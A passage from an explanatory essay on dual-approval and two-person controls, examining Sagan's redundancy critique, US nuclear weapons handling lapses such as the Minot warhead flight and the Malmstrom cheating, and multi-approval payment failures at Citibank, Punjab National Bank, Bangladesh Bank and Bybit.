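| 2-of-3, where the third can outvote a refusal | 97.2% | 0.725% |
| 2-of-3, where the third only replaces an absent manager | 97.2% | 0.25% |

The last rule keeps most of the benefit of both designs, because the third manager can stand in for someone who is away but cannot overrule someone who said no. Software can enforce this rule by closing a request at the first refusal. A dishonest clerk could still wait until the strictest manager is on holiday. The availability figures are accurate only if absences are unrelated, but a fire or network failure could make all three managers unavailable at once.

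### Why an extra checker can make things worse

If everyone else behaves as before, requiring an extra approval cannot increase wrongful approvals, because any payment that gets past three managers would also have got past the first two. An extra checker can lower safety only by changing how other people behave or by creating a new way for things to go wrong.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that both can happen. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure in three ways.

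Sagan began with common-mode failure. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he considered how many engines an aircraft should have. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine fails on 10% of flights, a rate set unrealistically high for clarity, a plane with one engine crashes on 10% of flights. With two engines the crash rate falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another backup.

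Adding a guard, like adding an engine, also adds a risk, because the new guard has a weapon and a pass and might help the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An approver who can only accept or refuse requests is much less dangerous, but the comparison applies if becoming an approver also gives someone an administrator's account or a copy of the secret.

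Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, where people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the mistake. Suppose a lone manager wrongly accepts 5% of bad payments, and that when two managers must both approve, each becomes less careful. If their errors are independent, the pair does worse than the lone manager only when each one's error rate exceeds 22%. That threshold falls to 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 9% if the correlation is 0.5, so it takes much less shirking to cancel the benefit of a second approval when the approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

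Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects the error survived partly because there were so many. The case doesn't prove this, since a smaller group might have missed the switches too. He adds a danger Sagan did not list. When a safeguard gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door. In a payment office, they might share a password so that invoices go out on time.

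The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they have a backup. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. The night before the launch, managers at Morton Thiokol supported a postponement because cold weather might stiffen a rubber seal in the booster rocket. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it, but the cold stiffened both seals. Other scholars explain the decision differently. Diane Vaughan, for instance, blamed a culture at NASA that accepted risky operations unless somebody could prove they were extremely unsafe.

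For payments, the total loss depends on how many bad requests reach the managers and what share of them get through. In the original example, adding the 10% manager to the 5% manager at a correlation of 0.3 roughly halves that share. If clerks then checked invoices less carefully and submitted twice as many bad payments, the company would lose about as much as it did with one manager.

### Keeping up the effort

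Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance but questioned how much. In Sagan's illustrative model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) noted that no public data supported any particular figure. If each additional guard instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force would do much better than Sagan's best case and would never become completely ineffective.

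Even with Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps if the guards' failures are independent. Two guards who are each 60% effective would then both fail 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single guard. The second guard raises the failure rate only if the correlation between their failures is above 0.375. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can staff a two-person rule for critical tasks, while a very small one may not have enough people.

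Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards while security seems inadequate. Infiltration by attackers, the simulation's version of common-mode failure, kept security below its target, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security backfire. The simulation used Sagan's hypotheses and no field data, so it can show that his argument is coherent but not that the effects are large. Sagan recalled at a CISAC (2017) panel at Stanford that his exchange with Bunn had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

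Bunn's answer to complacency was testing. US nuclear facilities hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, but the guards know when these happen and are unlikely to shirk during them. Approvers are easier to test by surprise, because a company can slip fake bad payments in among the real ones. These tests give a manager who hasn't seen a fraud for a year a reason to keep looking.

Seeded tests can also measure the correlation between the managers' errors if both managers judge the same fakes separately. The company then learns how often each manager fails and how often both do. But if the true rate of joint failure is 2.5%, the company should expect only five joint failures in 200 fakes, which gives a rough estimate at best. The test also covers only the tricks its designers thought of.

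Another remedy is to make each person answerable for a specific check. One manager might confirm the bank account by phone while the other matches the invoice to the delivery record, and each signs for their own task so that neither can assume the other has done it. The drawback is that each fact now gets one check instead of two, so if the first manager forgets to phone, nobody else will. For the most dangerous errors, a company may want both managers to make the same check from separate sources.

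### What it costs to corrupt two people

The calculations above assume that bad payments arrive by chance. Bell and Swain explicitly excluded sabotage from their method and assumed that all plant staff do what they believe is best for the plant. An attacker, however, chooses what to request, when to request it and sometimes which approver sees it.

The two managers in the earlier example each miss 5% of typing errors and 55% of forged invoices. Together they wrongly approve 3.25% of all bad payments, but an attacker would send only forgeries, and 30% of those get past both managers. If refusals led to no investigation, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. An error rate measured on ordinary mistakes is almost useless for estimating this risk.

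A better measure is the least an attacker must spend to obtain both approvals. If an outsider has to bribe each manager separately, the second approval adds the full price of the second bribe. If one forged invoice deceives both managers, or one piece of malicious software controls both accounts, the second approval adds little or nothing. A corrupt manager can already give one approval and needs only a partner to give the other. Recruiting one is risky, because a colleague who hears the plan might report it. A 2-of-3 rule makes recruiting easier, because the corrupt manager can approach whichever of two colleagues seems more likely to agree.

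Coercion can defeat a two-person rule even when both people are careful and honest, and it can take little effort compared with the value of what the rule protects. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped two managers' families, forced the managers to help and took £26 million.

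It is hard to say how often two insiders conspire. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. That figure is not the chance that a given approver would join a plot, because many of the thieves didn't need a partner. A two-key rule might even raise the share of conspiracies by stopping thieves who work alone. Still, in a survey of nuclear security experts that they cite, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, which suggests that many sites plan only for a lone insider. Bunn and Sagan recommend having a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, look for ways several insiders could steal material together. For a two-key rule, the team should also estimate what each route would cost and compare it with the value of what the keys protect, since two managers may be enough to protect a $10,000 payment but far too few to protect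 a vault.

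## Recorded lapses in nuclear two-person control

Crews have repeatedly broken the American rules for handling nuclear weapons. Official inquiries and reporters have described several lapses since 2007 in enough detail to show who should have checked what, and why they didn't. None involved an attacker, so they are better evidence of how checks weaken over time than of whether a two-person rule would stop a traitor.

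### Six warheads flown from Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the U.S. Air Force was taking the nuclear warheads out of cruise missiles at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota and flying the disarmed missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each B-52 bomber carried twelve missiles, six on a rack called a pylon under each wing. On 30 August, a B-52 made the flight with warheads still in all six missiles on one pylon.

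The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the mistake to a change of plan. Munitions staff at Minot had replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. The movement plan showed the change, but the documents that crews used for daily work still listed the original pair, so the crews collected a pylon that nobody had disarmed.

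A cruise missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, so the procedure required four groups to check the payload. A control centre also had to confirm the pylon's status. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* gives the Air Force's findings on several of these steps.

| Who should have checked | What the procedure required | What happened |
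|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Check every missile inside before any other work starts | Did not check properly |
| Convoy crew, which tows the pylon | Check the payload before towing | Did not inspect the missiles |
| Minot's control centre | Confirm the pylon's status in a database | Did not confirm it |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Check the payload before accepting it | Did not follow the procedure |
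| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | The navigator checked only the right wing, which carried the disarmed missiles |

Senator Carl Levin described the failures at a February 2008 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). In his account, which an Air Force general called "pretty accurate", one person, a deputy maintenance chief, noticed that the pylon was not the one on the schedule, but he neither told his supervisor nor asked anyone to check the payload. The general who had led the Air Force's investigation agreed that about 25 people had failed to do something their duties required.

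The pilots flew more than 1,400 miles without knowing they were carrying nuclear warheads. The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. In all, nobody noticed the warheads were missing for over 36 hours. The flight line at Minot lacked the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, because everyone there believed the missiles were harmless. The two-person rule has the same weakness, since people apply it only to weapons they know are present.

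A convoy crew at Barksdale finally found the warheads by checking the payloads as the procedure required. The crew knew no more than their colleagues at Minot. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability* quotes a Washington Post report that the base had no idea warheads were coming. A second checker who shares the first one's false belief can evidently still catch the mistake, as long as the check involves looking at the object itself.

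Four independent payload checks would have been strong protection. If each group overlooked a live warhead 5% of the time, all four would do so in only one of 160,000 such mix-ups. It is far more plausible that the crews had a common reason to skip the checks than that all four groups failed by chance, and the Defense Science Board found several such reasons.

The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews began hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. Staff had once marked pylons of disarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones all around. By 2007, staff at Minot used a single 8-by-10-inch sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to compare serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it still required this for intercontinental missile warheads.

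The Board also interviewed crews who had not taken part. Some did not think the word "verify" on their checklist required a physical check. Crews who read it that way can complete the checklist by trusting the previous crew, which reduces four checks to one. At Minot, the first crew had not done its check properly either.

### How far up the inquiries placed the blame

The Air Force's investigation blamed poor leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases. The service temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties and removed seven leaders, including a wing commander. A second Air Force study, the "blue ribbon review", found that the service's procedures were sound but that its focus on the nuclear mission had diminished since 1991.

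The Defense Science Board spread the blame much more widely. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told it that they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and new bomber crews trained for that mission only in a simulator. Handling the weapons had come to feel like an exercise. Inspectors had missed the decline, partly because an inspection could require a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the study, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

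The Board's explanation fits the evidence better because other crews were also confused about the procedure, which would be unlikely if a few undisciplined people had been the whole problem. Senator John Warner made a similar point in a statement for the hearing, observing that the Air Force's investigation described both an isolated incident and a long decline.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates then appointed a task force led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger. Its first report described how the Air Force had given nuclear work lower priority as conventional demands grew, according to Arms Control Today. Its second covered the whole Department of Defense. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) quotes Schlesinger on a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials, though the panel viewed the Navy more favorably.

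Inattention cannot explain all the later lapses, because the next ones recorded came from missile crews, and the Defense Science Board had singled out the intercontinental missile force as still "tightly focused" on its mission.

### Sleeping officers and open blast doors

On 12 July 2008, three officers of a missile crew at Minot fell asleep in a rest area above ground when they should have been watching a container of launch-code components. According to the Air Force's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, crew members disclosed the lapse themselves, and the codes stayed in locked containers whose combinations only the crew knew. Space War's *Missile crew falls asleep with nuclear code device* (2008) reported that the code component was no longer valid. The Air Force took the three off missile duty and docked their pay. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force also disciplined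 six other officers, including two squadron commanders.

Having three people on watch did not help, presumably because the same duty had tired them all. The lock still worked because it did not depend on anyone staying awake.

Neither launch officer in an underground control centre may sleep while its blast door is open. The instruction, quoted in International Business Times' *Air Force guards nuclear missiles left blast doors open while asleep* (2013), requires both officers to be "capable of detecting an unauthorized act" during that time.

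Two missile crews broke the rule against leaving the door open while one officer sleeps, according to Fox 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013). In April 2013, an officer at Minot left the door open to receive a meal from the site's chef. In May, a crew at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana let in a maintenance team.

In both cases, the officer who was awake could break the rule without asking anybody. Waking the partner might not have helped at Minot, because the partner admitted to similar misconduct "on a few occasions". KSL reported that the officer who had been asleep at Malmstrom lied about the door, then confessed and said that her crew commander had encouraged the lie. If she was right, one key holder used seniority to get the other to cover for both of them.

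Time pointed out that an intruder would still have had to pass many other safeguards before reaching the door. To put the two cases in proportion, an Air Force spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Wing Aces Nuclear Inspection* that missile crews stand more than 16,000 day-long alerts a year. But Air Force officials told the Associated Press that crews had broken the rule many more times without being detected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air Force nuclear officers left blast door open*. The rate of two cases in 16,000 alerts therefore includes only the crews the Air Force caught, and the actual rate was higher.

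### Shared test answers at Malmstrom

Launch officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100% because commanders sometimes decided promotions on these scores alone. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James and General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, described this pressure in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). A passing grade did not always keep officers on duty. In spring 2013 the wing at Minot sidelined 17 launch officers, according to MPR News' *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* (2013). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* puts the number at 19 and adds that the grade behind the decision was poor but passing.

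From November 2011 to November 2013, officers at Malmstrom used text messages to share answers to tests on emergency war orders, the messages that direct crews to target and launch missiles. Investigators nicknamed the four officers at the center of the cheating "the librarians", according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014).

The Air Force implicated 100 officers and cleared nine of them. The remaining 91 were almost half of Malmstrom's roughly 190 launch officers. The investigation's report substantiated 79 cases. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 officers had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

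If the wing had paired its officers at random, about 73% of the two-officer crews would have included at least one of the 91, and about 23% would have included two. The second figure was probably higher in practice if crew partners tended to share answers with each other.

The Air Force removed nine commanders, nearly the whole operational chain at the base, and the wing commander resigned. None of the nine had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson held them responsible for poor oversight. By February 2015, 16 officers had forfeited pay and been reprimanded, and most of the others had received milder administrative penalties, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

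The cheating matters for two-person control because, after two years of it, a perfect score was no longer good evidence that an officer could recognise a partner's wrong step. Copying answers did not let anyone launch a missile, and Wilson maintained that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass, which would limit the damage to their competence. But it would not restore confidence that they would report a colleague, because dozens of officers knew that others were breaking the rules. James said it could have gone very differently "if one person had spoken up".

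Both officers in a capsule needed perfect scores, and each could help the other get them. Their superiors did not provide a separate check. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators found leaders had demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short. In the investigators' survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed to some degree that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. One crew member called the squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters", and instructors at the training base had led students to expect help with tests.

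The officers in each pair thus had separate keys but the same incentives. The investigation shows that colleagues covered for one another over test scores, but it is uncertain whether that loyalty would have extended to more serious breaches. An officer who helps a friend with a monthly test might well refuse to join an unauthorised launch.

The Malmstrom wing received a perfect score in a nuclear safety inspection in October 2013, while the cheating was still going on. The cheating came to light only because investigators in a separate drug case searched officers' phones. The Air Force reported no evidence of cheating at its other two missile bases, but Wilson cited only interviews and questioning of crew members there, and officers who had hidden cheating for years could have hidden it from interviewers too.

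Wilson announced that the monthly tests would become pass or fail. The case suggests that testing is a risky remedy for complacency, because people have a strong reason to fake the results when frequent tests decide their careers. The Defense Science Board had earlier seen a related problem with inspections. It asked for broader inspections in 2008, but about three and a half years after the Minot flight it recommended reducing their number, as Kristensen notes in *Defense Science Board*.

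### The dispute over the zero code

Minuteman crews now need a code from outside before they can enable their missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a Princeton University researcher, claimed that until 1977 this code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. In a 2004 essay, he blamed the Air Force for worrying more about delayed launches than unauthorised ones, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the military replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

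Blair (2015) quotes the Air Force's own documents in response. A technical manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight code wheels and gives 00000000 as their normal setting. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch but none for entering a code. That step appears in the revised manual of March 1978.

Blair also quoted a declassified history from Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force at the time. The command wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, so it needed another way to prevent an unauthorised launch. It planned to remove the enabling code from the launch control centre and install a panel that required a code sent with the launch order.

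Maggelet (2019), in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, dismisses the story as a myth, partly because the launch panel has only six code wheels. According to Blair's documents, the 1973 panel had eight wheels, while the 1978 manual gives a setting with six positions, so this objection appears to fit only the later panel.

The command's history is the strongest part of Blair's case because it does not rely on his memory. If he quoted it accurately, the code was inside the launch control centre before the change. The exact digits are less certain, because the 1973 manual gives the zeros as the setting "under normal conditions". Crews might have changed them in a war, although the checklist has no step for doing so. On this evidence, the Air Force's denial is hard to accept for the years before 1977.

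Who held the code mattered more than its digits, because a code that the two launch officers already had could not stop them if they conspired. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty long before the rules allowed it, which sometimes left one officer awake in a room with both the keys and the code. The 1977 change relaxed the two-person rule, but it also denied both officers access to the code.

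### What the absence of a disaster can prove

No American nuclear weapon is known to have been detonated without authorisation in the roughly 80 years since the first were built. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk were the same every year, 80 years without an unauthorised detonation would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 3.7%. The real figure may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to show that.

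It is also unclear from the record how much credit the second person deserves. An officer quoted by F.E. Warren Air Force Base described the Minuteman as having "no single points of failure", and the more safeguards there are, the harder it is to isolate the effect of any one. Luck also helped. Levin pointed out that the B-52's pilots might have jettisoned the missiles in bad weather or after a mechanical fault, without knowing they were dropping plutonium.

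Most acts that two-person control prevents go unrecorded. A technician who decides against tampering with a weapon because a partner is watching leaves no trace. A partner who says "wrong switch" in time may not write a report.

Some lapses also go uncounted. The cheating at Malmstrom came to light through a drug inquiry, and the Department of Defense did not discover until March 2008 that it had lost track of nuclear weapon components in late 2006. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list mixes broken equipment with deliberate violations. Even a count of only the violations would not give a failure rate without the number of tasks that crews performed, and it would not show how one person working alone would have done.

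The number of recorded lapses can also rise because people have become more honest about them. The officers who fell asleep in 2008 admitted it, so their lapse was recorded, but officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about theirs, which went unrecorded for two years.

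## Payments that went wrong despite several approvals

Failed payment approvals are better documented than skipped checks on missiles, because the owner of the lost money usually wants it back. Courts, investigators and reporters have worked out much of what the approvers did or failed to do in four large losses. Each payment system required more than one approval, but a single mistake, person or piece of malicious software was enough to defeat that safeguard.

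### Citibank's $900 million mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal court in Manhattan, explained the error in his 2021 judgment. One group of lenders was leaving the loan, and the easiest way to record this in Citibank's software was to enter a repayment of the entire loan. Staff had to keep the principal, the sum originally borrowed, from going out by diverting it to an internal "wash account". Under the manual, they had to enter that account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker, who entered the payment, filled in only the "principal" field.

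Citibank required a maker, a checker and an approver for such payments. The maker and checker worked in India for a contractor, Wipro, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the "principal" field was enough to send the principal to an internal wash account, an easy mistake given the field's name. The checker saw the setting he expected and emailed the approver that the principal was going to the wash account. The approver told him to proceed.

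When the checker released the payment, the software warned him that funds would leave the bank but didn't show how much. Some money was supposed to leave, so he would have expected the same warning for a correct entry.

Staff noticed the mistake while reviewing the previous day's transactions. The approver at first thought the software was broken and reported a fault. A fourth colleague who misunderstood the "principal" field in the same way would probably have approved the payment too. Anyone who compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have seen that the payment was more than 100 times too large.

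Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others holding more than $500 million refused, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The bank's reputation for careful controls made its mistake look deliberate. *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (Claims Journal, 2022) reports that the lenders who refused argued they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would err so badly.

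Furman ruled for these lenders under a New York doctrine that can let creditors keep a mistaken payment if it discharges a debt. In September 2022 three appeal judges unanimously overturned his decision, because the loan was not due for another three years when Citibank made the payment. They also held that the payment was surprising enough that the lenders should have asked about it. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

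### One person in two roles at Punjab National Bank

Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large Indian state-controlled bank, issued "letters of undertaking", which were guarantees that it would repay a foreign bank if a customer did not. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), from Westminster Magistrates' Court in London, summarises PNB managers' evidence about the proper procedure. Under that procedure, the branch head approved a guarantee if the customer had enough credit or put up cash. Staff then sent it over SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and entered it in PNB's own ledger so that the bank knew what it might owe.

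Each SWIFT message was supposed to involve a maker, a checker and an authoriser. But Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), citing court documents and bank executives, reports that a deputy manager in Mumbai, Gokulnath Shetty, had passwords that let him act as both sender and reviewer. A more junior official could do the same in at least some cases. One executive said that busy staff took shortcuts and did each other's work. The Tribune, however, reported that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password illegally and shared it with people at the customer's company.

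Prosecutors allege that he used this access until he retired in May 2017 to issue guarantees for companies controlled by the jeweller Nirav Modi. Investigators put the total at 1,214 guarantees worth $3.73 billion, according to *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai, 2025). A PNB manager testified that Modi's companies used new loans to pay off old ones, which would have kept the scheme hidden while it grew. When the scheme stopped, 150 guarantees worth about $1 billion were outstanding. Roy's *Top executives at fraud-hit PNB misled RBI, CBI alleges* reports that PNB put its total loss at about $2.2 billion, including guarantees for companies headed by Modi's uncle.

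Several later checks should have exposed the guarantees. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) describes the bank's internal inquiry, which found failings by 54 officials. Shetty should have needed a senior official's consent for anything above 2.5 million rupees, but he somehow had unlimited approval powers. The average guarantee was nearly 80 times that limit. SWIFT was not linked to the ledger, so he could issue a guarantee without it appearing in the ledger. The branch was supposed to compare the two records by hand every day, and the investigators concluded that this step alone "would have nailed the whole act" early on.

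The regional office received only two of the branch's 12 monthly reports in 2017 but still certified that the branch was complying. Inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems. PNB required officers to move after three years and ordered Shetty's transfer three times, but he stayed for seven years. As at Minot, each group could assume that another had checked.

India's central bank warned banks in August 2016 about a similar fraud elsewhere and advised them to consider linking SWIFT to their ledgers. PNB put this off until a planned software upgrade. According to the Mumbai court's order, a general manager then falsely told the central bank that staff entered every guarantee in the ledger before sending it.

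The bank discovered the guarantees after Shetty had retired. In January 2018 Modi's companies asked for new ones, and a manager insisted on full cash cover. The companies replied that they had used the facility for years, but the bank found no record of approving one. A new person in the job had caught what years of reports and inspections missed, which is the usual argument for rotating staff.

The criminal case is unresolved. Shetty's lawyer has said that Shetty is not guilty. Modi denies wrongdoing, and his lawyers told the London court that the lending was an ordinary commercial arrangement known to everyone at PNB who needed to know. If so, the failure had less to do with the shared passwords and more to do with the bank's tolerance of missing ledger entries. The Mumbai court discharged one former executive director in September 2025 after finding no evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.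 Three Raymond Buildings (2026), the chambers of India's barristers in the case, reported in March 2026 that English judges had refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal.

### Stolen credentials at Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves got past the payment controls at Bangladesh's central bank without the consent of anyone authorized to approve payments. They broke into the bank's computers, stole login details for SWIFT and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps most of its reserves. Bangladesh Bank (2019) gave this account in a lawsuit against a Philippine bank and others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking team.

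The New York Fed said that SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders. Authentication shows that the sender used the right credentials, but not who the sender was. A rule requiring two logins at Bangladesh Bank would have added little protection if the intruders could collect both logins from the same network. The intruders erased files to hide what they had done, and they sent the orders at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend, when few people would be at work to notice.

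The thieves tried to move $951 million, according to Fortune (2016). Other banks blocked 30 of their 35 orders. Four others sent $81 million to the Philippines, and a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka came back because the thieves misspelled the recipient's name, Fortune reported. The banks therefore stopped or reversed about 91% of the attempted theft by value.

These banks were better protected than Bangladesh Bank's own systems because the thieves did not control the banks' computers, and some of the banks' checks covered where the money was going as well as who had apparently sent it. But luck also played a large part. Reuters later reported that the New York Fed held many of the orders because the word "Jupiter", in the address of the receiving branch in the Philippines, was also the name of a company under sanctions. The thieves might have taken far more if they had chosen another branch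 and spelled more carefully.

A second bank that notices a suspicious payment still needs a quick way to reach the first. According to Financial Advisor, Bangladeshi officials said they sent four emails and a fax asking the New York Fed to stop the payments. They said they could send stop orders over SWIFT only two days later, once their system was working again. The two banks then agreed on a "multi-tiered payment authentication system". Extra tiers would help most if at least one ran outside the network the thieves had entered, such as a call-back by phone.

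### A false display at Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 from a "multi-signature" wallet that held part of its customers' funds. Such a wallet releases money only after several people have signed, each with a key on their own device. This is a quorum rule like the one for Shamir's company cheques, except that nobody ever assembles a complete key. The Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea.

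Bybit's signers reviewed transfers on a web page run by Safe, an outside supplier. Sygnia, a security company Bybit hired to investigate, found that the attackers had altered this page. It displayed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets, but the signers' devices received an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices did not show that instruction in plain language, so the signers relied on the web page to know what they were signing.

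The attackers did not have to steal a signer's key or corrupt a signer. Two more required signers would have seen the same false page. The signers' errors were almost perfectly correlated for this attack, though they might have been independent for an ordinary typing error.

A better safeguard would have been a second program, from a different supplier and on a different computer, that decoded the instruction and showed what it would do. NIST asks for this kind of separation in file filters. Bybit could also have delayed very large changes for some hours, but a delay only helps if somebody uses it to look at the real instruction.

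### Separate people, credentials and information

The four cases differ in which kind of separation was missing.

| Case | Separate people | Separate credentials | Separate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | Yes | Yes | No. All three relied on the same setting, and nobody checked the total |
| Punjab National Bank, as alleged | Required, but one person could fill two roles | No | No. The ledger that others relied on had no entries |
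| Bangladesh Bank | No authorised person approved the orders | No. Intruders had what they needed | Only at other banks |
| Bybit | Yes | Yes | No. The signers relied on one web page |

The manual at Citibank gave the correct procedure, but the three approvers still shared a wrong belief about the software. Different information would have helped only if somebody understood it. It would have been better to show them the total leaving the bank, because they could have recognised $900 million as wrong without knowing how the three fields worked.

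The order of repairs also matters. At PNB, a clearer display would have helped little while one person could approve his own messages. Bybit had already separated its keys, so a second display would have helped it more than another signer.

These cases, like the nuclear lapses, can't show how often a second approver stops a bad payment, because refusals rarely lead to court cases or news reports.

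### What fraud surveys can establish

The best-known figures on controls and losses come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The ACFE collected 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners, all investigated by its members. For each of 18 controls, it compared the median loss at organisations that had the control with the median loss at those that did not.

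Dual control is not among the 18 controls. The closest is probably management review, which may include approving payments beforehand but can also mean examining accounts afterwards. The median loss was 55% lower in organisations with management review ($84,000) than in those without it ($186,000). The median duration of a fraud was 10 months with management review and 18 months without it.

ACFE describes controls as "associated with" lower losses, which doesn't establish that the controls caused them. Organisations that review payments also tend to do other things well. Among those with at least 100 employees, 79% had management review and 85% had a hotline for reporting fraud, compared with 41% and 24% of smaller ones. Size alone doesn't explain the gap in losses between organisations with and without controls, since the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and $123,000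 at the largest. Better accountants, honest leadership or closer supervision might explain it.

Differences in losses may not be caused by the controls themselves. Organisations with a code of conduct had a median loss 50% lower than those without, the same difference as for surprise audits. A written code might deter some people, but it is unlikely to work as well as an unannounced visit from an auditor. More likely, organisations without a code often have many other weaknesses.

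The survey also leaves out frauds that controls prevented, which can make a good control look bad. Suppose eight employees at different companies, each acting alone, steal $50,000 apiece, and two groups steal $300,000 apiece. The median loss is $50,000 and the total is $1 million. If dual control stopped all the lone thieves but neither group, the total would fall to $600,000, but the median would rise to $300,000. This could matter in practice, because the median loss in ACFE's data was $55,000 for frauds by one person and $324,000 for frauds by three or more.

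The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A control that catches many small thefts early adds small cases to the sample and lowers the median, even if it has no effect on large thefts.

Investigators' explanations offer some support for controls. They named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, people overriding existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. But they made these judgements after the fraud, when a missing check is easy to see. Among respondents whose organisations changed their controls, 98% expected the changes to be at least somewhat effective, but ACFE did not follow up to see whether they were.

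A bank could get much stronger evidence by introducing a second approval at randomly chosen branches first and comparing their total losses with those at the other branches. The comparison would need to run for several years, because a scheme like the one alleged at PNB can go undetected for six years.

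## What trials and observation show about double-checks in medicine and aviation

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Researchers have compared this with a check by one nurse, both on wards and in simulations with planted errors. Two nurses caught more errors than one in some simulations, but the largest observational study of hospital wards found no benefit from the required double-checks.

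### Two nurses against one

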